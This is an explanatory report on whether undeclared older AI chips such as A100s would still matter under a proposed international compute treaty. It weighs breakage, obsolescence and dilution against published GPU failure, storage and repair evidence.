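# Do old AI chips stop mattering? Failure, obsolescence and the counting of untraced accelerators

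## What would it mean for old AI chips to stop mattering?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nearly all the arithmetic involved is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first developed for video games), such as the A100 and the H100. Google makes its own, called TPUs. Developers train a large model by connecting thousands of accelerators so that they work on it together.

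The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. No real workload reaches the peak, so estimating how long a run takes also requires the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

Some researchers want governments to limit AI development by treaty, which would require a way to catch cheats. Chips are easier to count than software, which anyone can copy for free, because they are physical, expensive and made in a small number of factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips through their supply chain over hunting for secret data centres. They argue that a covert data centre may be hard to spot, and that developers will be able to spread one training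 run over many sites as techniques improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, published a *Summary* of the paper. The *Summary* concedes that the amount of computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. However, the most capable models tend to come from the largest runs.

A treaty of this kind would probably start with a chip count, in which states declare who holds which AI chips and others verify the declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation treaties, which oblige most states to declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material. Inspectors then check the declared sites. The precedent is also a warning, because an early version of the system concentrated on declared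 facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case, the weapons programme was exposed or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

### Untraced chips, and the case for ignoring them

Some chips already sold will not appear in any declaration. Many pass from Nvidia to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, then perhaps to a distributor, then to a customer who may resell them or go bankrupt. Tracing them requires a surviving record of every step, and smugglers deliberately avoid leaving any. MIRI's researchers think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The width of that range reflects how little anyone outside the trade knows, and the researchers show no calculation behind the estimate.

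Suppose a buyer acquired 10,000 A100s in 2021 and never declares them. The people counting chips know from Nvidia's sales that these once existed, but not where they are or who has them.

Finding such chips would be slow and intrusive, so a treaty might leave them out and count only chips from some cutoff date onwards. The argument for this is that some old chips will have broken, the rest will cost more to run than they are worth, and Nvidia and its competitors are making new chips so fast that any old ones that remain will soon be a negligible share of the total.

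### A treaty draft to measure against

Whether a hidden stock of chips matters depends on what the rules forbid, so it helps to choose one set of rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, November 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which aims to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities.

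The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is three times the limit for new models.

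The draft also controls hardware to enforce the training limits. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One is the power of a single Nvidia H100, which the draft sets at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a declared and monitored site, and member states have 120 days to locate and register all such clusters.

The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. At half of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, an unmonitored owner of that many chips could reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely cross the threshold by accident.

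A cluster also exceeds the limit if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues added this memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters, and it strongly affects older chips.

### How much of an H100 is an A100?

The table compares five Nvidia chips. The V100 figures come from Nvidia (2019), the A100 figures from Nvidia (2021) and the H100 figures from Nvidia's product page. For the B200, Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives the speed and power of a board of eight chips, and Nvidia's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) give the memory. The B300, a later chip in the same Blackwell generation, is listed in its fastest form.

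"16-bit" and "8-bit" refer to the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Nvidia often advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a model and doubles the advertised speed. The table lists speeds without that doubling, which engineers call dense speeds.

| Chip | Announced | Peak dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak dense FP8 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Maximum power (W) | H100-equivalents, 16-bit |
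|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | none | 16 or 32 | 300 | 0.13 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | none | 40 or 80 | 400 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 700 | 1 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 180 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | up to 288 | 1,400 | 2.5 |

If "old" means at least two hardware generations behind the newest chip on sale, the A100 is old, because the H100's generation and Blackwell both came after it.

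An A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an H100 does 989 trillion, so an A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100. The H100 can also calculate in FP8, an 8-bit format for decimal numbers, which doubles its speed to 1,979 trillion. The A100 has no FP8 mode, so an A100 working in 16 bits counts as only about 0.16 of an H100 working in FP8. The A100 does have a fast 8-bit mode for whole numbers, which Nvidia uses in its benchmarks for running finished models.

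The right figure depends on the work. Nvidia advertises the H100 as up to four times as fast as the A100 at training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. That would make an A100 worth at least a quarter of an H100 on that job, which falls between the other two figures, though this is Nvidia's projection for its own new product.

The MIRI draft defines the H100-equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic but assumes 8-bit when calculating how long 16 H100s would need for a forbidden run. About 50 A100s count as 16 H100-equivalents under this definition, but at the same utilisation they would take roughly two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24, twice as long as the draft's timings suggest.

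Measured by memory, however, the larger A100 is no more obsolete than the H100, since both carry 80 gigabytes. Seventeen of these A100s are enough to exceed the draft's memory limit, even though their combined computing power is far below its computing limit.

The 10,000 undeclared A100s convert to about 3,150 H100-equivalents in 16-bit terms, or about 1,600 if the H100s run in FP8. That is roughly 100 to 200 times what the draft allows in an unmonitored cluster. To stay under the memory limit by splitting up the stock, an owner would need 625 separate sites for the 80-gigabyte version or 313 for the 40-gigabyte version, though the draft forbids such splitting.

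A stock of this size might also go undetected. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They consider detection unclear at 1,000 and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. A single building holding all 10,000 A100s would fall in the uncertain range.

### Breakage, obsolescence and dilution

The case for ignoring old chips runs together three mechanisms that need quite different evidence.

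Breakage is the simplest. If a fixed fraction *f* of the working chips fails permanently each year, the fraction left after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*. At a hypothetical failure rate of 5% a year, about 7,700 of the 10,000 A100s would still work after five years, and at 20% about 3,300 would. Halving the stock in five years would take a rate of about 13% a year, and reducing it to 50 chips, or 16 H100-equivalents, would take about 65%. So anyone who relies on breakage to empty the hidden stock needs evidence of very high failure rates. The failures also have to be permanent, because a chip that works again after a restart or a repair has not left the stock, and the rate has to hold for chips that spend years in a warehouse as well as for chips in constant use.

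A chip is economically obsolete when its owner would do better financially by replacing it or switching it off, even if it still works perfectly. Evidence of this would come from company accounts, rental prices and electricity bills, but it would only describe owners who want a profit. A government or group that hides chips to train a forbidden model may be willing to run them at a loss. And if an owner sells an obsolete chip to a dealer, it becomes another chip whose location is unknown. The MIRI draft therefore treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

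Dilution is the fall in the old stock's share of world computing power as new chips arrive. If the world total grows by a factor *g* each year, the share of a fixed stock after *t* years is its original share divided by *g*^*t*. If the total doubles every year, again a made-up rate, the share shrinks 32-fold in five years. Estimating dilution requires evidence about production, not about the condition of the old chips. If none of them broke, the 10,000 A100s would still supply 3,150 H100-equivalents after five years.

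### Share and absolute capacity

"Stop mattering" can mean that old chips make up a negligible share of the world's computing power, or that they can no longer do anything the treaty is meant to prevent. Breakage contributes to both, as does obsolescence if the retired chips are actually destroyed, but dilution only reduces their share.

The same stock can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the world had 10 million H100-equivalents. The 10,000 A100s would then be only about 0.03% of the total, but still some 200 times the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

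If the fear is that a secret project will win a race, the natural measure is its share of the world's chips, since a project with a few thousandths of them will struggle to overtake rivals who hold the rest. Absolute capacity makes more sense as the measure if a training run of a certain size is dangerous whatever others do, as Scher and colleagues argue in reply to the dilution argument.

An absolute test has its own difficulty, because the amount of computation needed to do something dangerous falls as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. If that trend continued, the 10,000 A100s would become more useful to a cheat without anyone adding a chip. Two-thirds of those still working would have to fail each year to keep the capability they could produce from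 rising. The draft treaty restricts research on algorithms partly for this reason, so how much old chips can still do depends in part on whether those restrictions hold.

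## How often do AI chips fail in large clusters?

The figure most often quoted for how fast AI chips die is 9% a year. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta published a breakdown of what stopped the job over 54 days. There were 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned and 419 were not. Meta blamed 148 of the unexpected ones on faulty GPUs and another 72 on the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. (Meta's table gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, when it is really 35.3%. The counts add up to 419, so the mistake is probably in the percentage.)

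To get an annual rate, add the 148 and the 72, divide by the number of chips, and scale up from 54 days to a year:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for the hardware site Tom's Hardware, Shilov gave this 9% annual rate and tripled it to conclude that about 27% of the chips would fail within three years. With compounding, the figure is closer to 25%. The choice of which faults to count matters more than compounding. Meta's table has several smaller groups of GPU faults, and including them raises the count to 268 and the annual rate to 11%.

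### Why 9% is not a death rate

An interruption is anything that stops the job. Llama 3's training was synchronous, meaning the chips worked in lockstep, so a fault in one could halt all 16,384. The job then restarted from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's progress. Meta's table does not show whether the chip at fault was reset, repaired or swapped for a spare. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, but more than three chips may have died, because software can remove a bad server from a job without human help.

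Counting every interruption as a chip death gives implausible totals. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through faults, quotes a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, or about 1,100 failures a year. If each had killed a chip, the job would have lost more chips in a year than it was running on. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), reports over 40 interruptions in two weeks for Meta's earlier OPT-175B model on 992 A100s, which is also about one per chip per year.

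One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, in which 37 interruptions from numerical errors were traced to seven servers.

Their data also show that the rate depends heavily on the operator. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, while the Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computation and HBM caused 205 of the 678 interruptions they list. The calculation that gave 9% for Llama 3 gives about 3% here. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a fall in computation faults to earlier work on specific faults and to the aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs.

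The 3% figure is unreliable, though, because the same paper gives a failure every 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as often as 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers would imply. If the mix of causes stayed the same, the annual figure would be back at about 9%.

Interruption counts can also miss chips that failed permanently. A job isn't interrupted when a GPU fails a test between jobs, or when an operator has already removed a GPU suspected of being faulty. So 9% is probably well above the true rate of permanent failures for the Llama 3 cluster, but it is not a strict upper limit.

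### Replacements are much rarer than errors

A better source is a cluster whose staff recorded both errors and replacements. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied one such cluster, Delta at the University of Illinois, using logs from 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days.

The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, or more than 13 per chip per year. In the same period the operators replaced four chips, all because they would not start up. That is about 0.4% of the chips a year, and one replacement for every 3,700 errors. The H100s logged 1,821 errors, and the operators replaced two chips, or 0.8% a year.

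Most of the A100 errors are poor indicators of the chip's health. About 8,900 came from the unit that manages access to memory, and buggy user programs can cause such errors. Another 3,900 occurred when a small control processor on the GPU stopped responding and needed a reset or a reboot. These faults are a serious nuisance to anyone running a job, but the chip usually works again afterwards.

The A100 result rests on only four replacements and the H100 result on only two. If failures are independent, the A100 result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.9% a year, and the H100 result with anything from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's chips also ran in easy conditions. Liquid cooling kept them at an average of about 40°C, and the A100s were in use only 51% of the time and the H100s 41%. The H100s were a variant that shares a module with an Nvidia processor, so their failure rate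 may not apply to ordinary H100 servers.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 B200s, which belong to Blackwell, the generation after the H100, as they trained the Korean language model Solar Open. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, counted 13 GPU hardware failures in 55 days. That is equivalent to 17 failures per 100 chips per year, nearly twice the Llama 3 figure.

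Ten of those 13 failures left error codes from Nvidia's driver. The prescribed response to each code is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Three of the ten failures occurred on one server. Lablup reports that one GPU was replaced, a rate of 1.3% a year, but with only one replacement the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about 7%.

Some early Blackwell trouble came from the wiring between chips. Nvidia also sells Blackwell as the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which copper wiring joins 72 GPUs. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in August 2025 that this wiring was still unreliable after burn-in, a period of heavy running meant to expose weak parts before training starts. At that point, they knew of no large training run completed on these racks. A rack with bad wiring can be useless for training even if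 all 72 chips work.

The longest record comes from much older hardware, the some 19,000 Nvidia K20X GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting failure times, uses cleaned records for 19,319 of them and counts only the first failure of any GPU. In 1,127 cases the GPU "fell off the bus", meaning the server's main processor lost contact with it. Another 3,093 GPUs had a double-bit error, in which two bits of stored data flip together and the built-in error correction can detect the damage but not undo it.

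Together these make 4,220 first failures, or 22% of the chips. If every chip had served for all of Titan's nearly seven years, the average would be about 3.2% a year. The true rate of first failures is probably higher, because Titan had an old and a new batch of GPUs, according to *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025), so some chips served for less time. But the figure could overstate permanent losses, because a first failure did not always end a chip's service. Both errors could lead to a replacement, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but the same position in the machine could fail several times.

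The table puts these counts on one scale.

| Fleet | Chips | Period | Event counted | Events | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Interruptions blamed on GPUs or HBM | 220 | 9 |
| Delta | 448 A100s | 895 days | Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,350 |
| Delta | 448 A100s | 895 days | Replacements | 4 | 0.4 |
| Delta | 608 H100s | 146 days | Critical errors | 1,821 | 750 |
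| Delta | 608 H100s | 146 days | Replacements | 2 | 0.8 |
| Solar Open cluster | 504 B200s | 55 days | GPU hardware failures | 13 | 17 |
| Solar Open cluster | 504 B200s | 55 days | Reported replacements | 1 | 1.3 |
| Titan | 19,319 K20Xs | Nearly 7 years | First serious failures | 4,220 | 3.2 |

None of the rows counts permanent losses. Replacements come closest, but a replaced chip may return to use after a repair, and an operator may keep a flawed chip running because it still does some work. For chips in their first two or three years, the replacement rates suggest permanent losses of around 1% a year or less, so 4% is a cautious assumption and 9% is a very cautious one.

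### What wears a chip out

Heat causes much of the damage to AI chips. The silicon, the base it is mounted on and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, so the joints between them flex slightly each time the chip heats and cools. This can eventually crack solder and loosen connectors. Cui and colleagues name contact failure from repeated heating and cooling as one cause of GPUs "falling off the bus", which means the host computer can no longer communicate with them.

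A chip in constant use is still subject to this fatigue, because its load keeps changing. In the Llama 3 run, tens of thousands of GPUs cut or raised their power draw together when they paused to save a checkpoint or waited for data from one another. Lablup found that such pauses occurred about every two and a quarter hours. Neither source measured how much fatigue these swings cause.

Even steady high temperatures damage a chip by speeding up the slow decay of its transistors and fine metal wiring. Titan provides some evidence of heat's long-term effects. Each of its cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs, with cold air entering at the bottom, and *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) describes a stable temperature difference between the cages. GPUs in the top cage had lower survival rates than those in the bottom cage for both kinds of failure.

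HBM is made of stacked layers, so heat from the inner ones is hard to remove. On Delta, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once every 89,000 hours, while an A100 had one about every 283,000 hours. The H100s had 96 gigabytes of memory each and the A100s had 40, which explains most of the gap. Cui and colleagues suspect that taller stacks and lower signalling voltages explain some of the rest.

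Modern GPUs can work around some memory damage. The A100 and H100 each have 512 spare rows of memory, and when a row goes bad, the chip substitutes a spare at the next reset. Delta's A100s never ran out of usable spares in 895 days. The H100s had eight failed substitutions in 146 days, and memory faults led to both H100 replacements. The K20X in Titan had no spare rows, so some errors that counted as failures there would be routine repairs on an A100.

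The number of rows replaced is also a rough measure of a chip's health. Lablup tracked one B200 whose count rose slowly at first, then surged past 200 within a week and eventually reached 254. The hardware had corrected all of these errors, Nvidia advises operators to ignore corrected errors, and the driver logged no failure code. Then the server stopped detecting the GPU, and the operators replaced it, which was the only replacement in Lablup's report.

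### Early failures, a steady period and late wear-out

Engineers often describe the failure rate of hardware over time as a bathtub curve. The rate is high at first, while parts with manufacturing defects fail. It then drops to a low, fairly steady level, and rises again as the remaining parts wear out.

The first part of the curve is easy to see in GPU clusters. Delta had a critical error every 0.15 hours while its staff were still testing the machine and replacing bad parts, and every 1.4 hours in normal operation. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the testing period and another type of GPU. Only 4 of its 848 GPUs had a certain severe kind of memory error, and one of the four produced 99% of those errors. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models trained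 on a brand-new cluster, also cites the cluster's newness as a reason to expect faulty GPUs.

This affects how far the results of the short studies can be extrapolated. The Solar Open cluster was an early B200 installation, so its failure rate may partly reflect defects that would soon have been eliminated. An A100 that has worked since 2021 passed that stage long ago.

In the middle of the curve, Delta's A100s showed no clear upward or downward trend in errors over two and a half years of normal operation. None of the other studies of A100s or newer chips described here covers a longer period, so these studies cannot show when wear-out begins.

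The only substantial evidence for that comes from Titan. In the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, software engineer Goedecke reads survival rates off a graph in the original study of Titan's failures. In the coolest cage, over 95% of the GPUs were still working after three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in that cage's lowest positions and somewhat over 60% in its highest.

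A fall from 95% to 60% in three years means losses of about 14% a year, while the same chips had previously failed at under 2% a year. The rate hardly changed for chips in the lowest positions. If Goedecke has read the graph correctly, wear-out started between years four and six for the worst-placed chips in the coolest cage and had barely begun for the best-placed ones. He did not check how the original study handled GPUs that operators replaced as a precaution, which could change these numbers.

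It is not known whether A100s follow the same course past year five. Their higher power draw and stacked memory could make them wear out sooner than the K20X. But they also have spare memory rows, and many have better cooling than Titan's upper cages did. Goedecke cites an anonymous online comment that a university cluster lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year, but this is weak evidence. The operators who could settle the question have mostly said only in general terms that their old chips are still in service.

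### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

A much more pessimistic estimate has circulated since 2024. Shilov reported that an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected a data-centre GPU to last one to two years at typical utilisation, and three at most. If that were true, nearly all the A100s from 2021 would already have failed.

Shilov warned that he could not verify who the architect was. Goedecke traced the quote to a social media post by an anonymous investor. The post's screenshot resembles the interviews sold by Tegus, a firm that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions. Goedecke suspects that such interviews reward people for sounding confident. He also points out that someone who knew Google's real failure rate would probably have quoted it. The quote gives no counts and does not describe the fleet.

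The architect's estimate can still be compared with clusters whose failures were counted. Suppose "three years at most" meant only that half of all GPUs are dead after three years, which is a generous reading. At a constant rate, about 21% would fail each year. Delta would then have lost around 190 of its 448 A100s during the study, but its operators replaced four. The Llama 3 cluster would have lost about 550 GPUs in 54 days, but Meta recorded only 268 unexpected interruptions from GPU faults of every kind.

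The Llama 3 comparison cannot rule out a sudden rise in permanent failures in the second or third year, because the run lasted only 54 days and used fairly new chips. Titan is better evidence on that point, since over 95% of the GPUs in its coolest cage lasted more than three years.

Harder use is unlikely to explain the difference between four replacements and 190, since the architect was talking about chips at 60% to 70% utilisation and Delta's A100s averaged 51%. Large training runs are about as demanding as GPU work gets. During stable training on the Solar Open cluster, the GPUs were busy over 99% of the time. Shilov notes that the Llama 3 run used only 38% of the chips' peak speed, and appears to treat this as a sign that they were lightly loaded. But a chip can be busy all the time and still reach only 38% of its peak, because it spends part of that time moving data.

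As a general estimate of physical lifespan, one to three years does not fit any of the fleets with published counts. Chips could still fail within three years in a badly cooled data centre, and the architect may have been thinking of how long a GPU is worth keeping rather than how long it works.

### What is left of the 10,000 A100s

Measured rates can now replace the made-up ones in the survival formula, (1 − *f*)^*t*. If the annual failure rate *f* changes with age, the formula becomes (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₜ), with one factor for each year.

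The next table applies this to the 10,000 undeclared A100s bought in 2021. Its last row is modeled on the worst-placed GPUs in Titan's coolest cage, with losses of 2% a year for three years and 14% a year after that.

| Assumed annual failure rate | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years | Time until half are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Delta's A100 replacements) | 9,800 | 9,600 | over 170 years |
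| 4% (a little above Titan's average) | 8,200 | 6,600 | 17 years |
| 9% (Llama 3 interruptions, read as deaths) | 6,200 | 3,900 | 7.3 years |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 7,000 | 3,300 | 7.2 years |

The 170 years in the first row comes from extrapolating a failure rate from the flat part of the bathtub curve far beyond the data, so it is not a forecast. The ten-year column has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because no public record covers A100s for anywhere near that long. The five-year column is more reliable, but it also assumes that the owner runs the chips continuously and never repairs one, although a hidden stock might spend years in storage.

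Faults that do not permanently disable chips would delay a covert project's work without reducing its computing capacity. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training, a job on 10,000 GPUs would stop unexpectedly about five times a day. Meta had more interruptions than that and still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, but it had good automation and skilled staff, and a covert project might have neither.

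Even if 9% failed each year, the 6,200 chips left after five years would supply nearly 2,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic, about 120 times what the MIRI draft allows in an unmonitored cluster. At that rate, the stock would take 56 years to shrink to the 50 A100s that fit under that computing limit. Failures could eliminate the stock much sooner only if A100s wear out abruptly at some age beyond those covered in the published studies.

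## Do stored or repaired chips wear out more slowly?

Published failure rates come from chips in busy clusters, but the owner of the 10,000 undeclared A100s could leave them in a warehouse, run them only occasionally, or maintain them to last a decade.

Titan offers some direct evidence on lighter use. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, many of the machine's GPUs began to fail in 2016 because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding into silver sulphide. At one stage Titan was losing several nodes a day. GPUs were more likely to fail if they ran hotter or if the scheduler kept them busy with extra jobs to fill gaps.

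Both kinds of failure in Titan's records, lost contact with the GPU and double-bit memory errors, were typical signs of a failing resistor, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). The late rise in failures therefore seems largely due to one bad component, and A100s may not repeat it. But the flaw surprised Titan's operators after more than three years of service, and a similar one in the A100 could affect thousands of boards at about the same age.

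### What ages a chip that is switched off

Several of the main causes of wear need power. Current slowly pushes metal atoms along a chip's thinnest wires until a gap opens, and voltage degrades the insulation in its transistors. Solder fatigue comes mainly from changes in the chip's workload. All of this nearly stops when a chip is unplugged and kept at a steady temperature.

Chemical damage continues in storage. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Electronic components* (2017), a standard on storing semiconductors for more than a year, describes how moisture and traces of chlorine or fluorine corrode metal, which can break a circuit or short it. Silver also tarnishes by reacting with sulphur, so a fault like Titan's could in principle develop on a shelf, though probably more slowly than in a hot cabinet.

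Dry air prevents most corrosion. I-Connect007's *Long-Term Storage of Electronic Components and Compositions* reports that metals start to oxidise at a humidity between 40% and 70%, depending on the metal, and that nothing corrodes in extremely dry air.

Moisture can also soak into a chip's plastic package and separate its layers. Heating a damp chip quickly turns the water to steam, which can crack the package. Engineers call this popcorning, and it is a particular risk in repairs because replacing a soldered part means heating it.

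Some faults can develop even in dry storage. Tin plating can grow fine metal whiskers that cause short circuits, and heat can open small voids in a chip's wiring even when the chip is unpowered. Memory that holds a device's built-in software can lose its contents, and the device may then fail to start. A GPU with this fault might be physically intact, but fixing it would require a copy of the software and the equipment to load it.

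The main processor may be one of the safer parts to store. It connects to its circuit board through a grid of solder balls, and IEC knows of no mechanism that makes such packages less reliable in a suitable warehouse if they are properly protected from moisture. However, that judgement applies to loose components, and a stored A100 is already mounted on a board with many other parts. The standard covers capacitors and resistors in a separate volume. Server power supplies often contain liquid-filled capacitors, which can dry out with age, but these are ordinary parts that a technician can replace.

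### Evidence from other electronics

Nobody appears to have published a study of AI accelerators after years in storage. The closest evidence is about simpler chips and military equipment.

Texas Instruments, which makes mostly small, inexpensive chips, tested 56 batches that had spent 10 to 21 years in its warehouses. *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, by Smith, Lange and colleagues, reports no loss of reliability. Nearly 500 sample chips were soldered without a failure. That result is weak evidence about A100s that are already on their boards, but the researchers also identified no storage mechanism that would harm a chip's electrical performance. They treat powered tests at high temperature as the worst case, harsher than storage.

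They also give a failure rate of under ten per billion hours for the company's analogue chips, which is less than 0.01% a year. The rate for a GPU module would be higher because it contains many components, and the failure of any of several could disable it.

Texas Instruments benefits from showing that old stock is sound. The chips in its study were also unused, and the warehouses stayed below 30°C and 80% humidity. The most complex chip had 104 connections, far fewer than an A100. An earlier company report, *BGA Package Component Reliability After Long-Term Storage* (Key, Lange and Madsen, 2009), covered solder-ball packages, the type that GPUs use. Its conclusion, according to Smith and colleagues, was a storage life of more than ten years.

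Armed forces have studied this question for decades, because a missile may sit in storage for years and then have to work immediately. Malik's *Storage Reliability Analysis Summary Report* (1978) analysed failures of unpowered missile electronics for a US Army programme that had gathered about 20 billion hours of storage data. A later US Air Force report, RADC's *Impact of Non-Operating Periods on Equipment Reliability* (1985), developed separate failure models for switched-off equipment. Both reports assume that idle parts fail, at a rate that depends on the part and its surroundings.

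Switching equipment on and off causes damage of its own. Dauer, Cottrell and Gagnier calculated separate failure rates for dormancy and power cycles in *Dormancy and Power On-Off Cycling Effects on Electronic Equipment and Part Reliability*. An owner who starts up a stored cluster every week to check it would put the solder through many more cycles than one who leaves it alone. Light use therefore doesn't reduce wear in proportion to the drop in operating hours.

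A loss of 1% a year is a reasonable, perhaps pessimistic, working guess for chips stored in a dry warehouse, but the studies behind it cover much simpler hardware.

### China's repair trade

Failed chips can often be repaired, and a repair industry has grown up in China. The United States banned exports of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, so Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace them there. Elsewhere, Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs under a warranty that normally lasts three years.

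BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story from July, says about a dozen small companies offered repairs. One, which had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years, took on AI chips in late 2024 and was soon repairing up to 500 a month. It could test repaired chips in a room that held up to 256 servers and simulated a customer's data centre. Another company could repair up to 200 a month. Both worked mostly on H100s but also A100s. They tested software, fixed fans, diagnosed and repaired circuit boards and memory, and replaced broken parts.

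The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU ($1,400 to $2,800), and the second charged about 10% of the GPU's original price. At the time, a server with eight Nvidia H20s, weaker chips designed for the Chinese market, cost more than 1 million yuan, or about 125,000 yuan per GPU. A repair therefore cost at most 16% of that per-GPU price.

Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. If that means half of all GPUs break down within that time, between 13% and 29% break down each year, far above the replacement rates published for clusters. However, repairers mostly see broken chips, and they benefit when people believe chips break often. Their figure also covers any fault that needs repair, including a dead fan.

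The repair volumes are also inconclusive. At full capacity, the two companies could fix 8,400 chips a year, which would be 8.4% of China's smuggled H100s if MIRI's low estimate of 100,000 is right, but 0.84% if there are a million. The other repairers' volumes and the number of A100s in the country are unknown.

The reporting shows that commercial workshops can repair some failed A100s and H100s without Nvidia's help, at a price customers will pay. But all the trade sources were anonymous, and none gave a success rate.

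### How repair changes the survival curve

If technicians can repair a fraction *r* of the chips that break each year, the annual loss in the survival formula falls from *f* to *f*(1 − *r*), and the share still working after *t* years is

(1 − *f*(1 − *r*))^*t*

For a stock that runs for *a* years and then sits in storage for *b* years, with a different failure rate in each state, the share without repairs is

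(1 − *f*ᵤ)^*a* × (1 − *f*ₛ)^*b*

where *f*ᵤ is the rate in use and *f*ₛ the rate in storage.

The table applies these formulas to the 10,000 A100s. It uses the very cautious 9% rate from Llama 3's interruptions and the pattern based on Titan's worst-placed GPUs. The repair fractions are hypothetical, and the 1% storage rate is a guess.

| How the owner treats the chips | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years |
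|---|---|---|
| Constant use, 9% break a year, no repairs | 6,200 | 3,900 |
| The same, half of failures repaired | 7,900 | 6,300 |
| The same, four-fifths repaired | 9,100 | 8,300 |
| Two years of use at 9%, then storage at 1% | 8,000 | 7,600 |
| Constant use, 2% for three years, then 14%, no repairs | 7,000 | 3,300 |
| The same, half of failures repaired | 8,400 | 5,800 |

The repair formula assumes that a repaired chip is as reliable as any other chip of its age. In practice, a repaired chip may be more likely to fail again, and repairs may succeed less often as the stock ages.

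Dead chips are also a source of parts. Suppose 10,000 GPU modules each consist of only a processor package and a circuit board, and 80% of the packages and 80% of the boards still work. If the faults are independent, only 64% of the modules, or 6,400, work, because each needs both parts. A technician who could freely combine the good parts would have 8,000 working modules.

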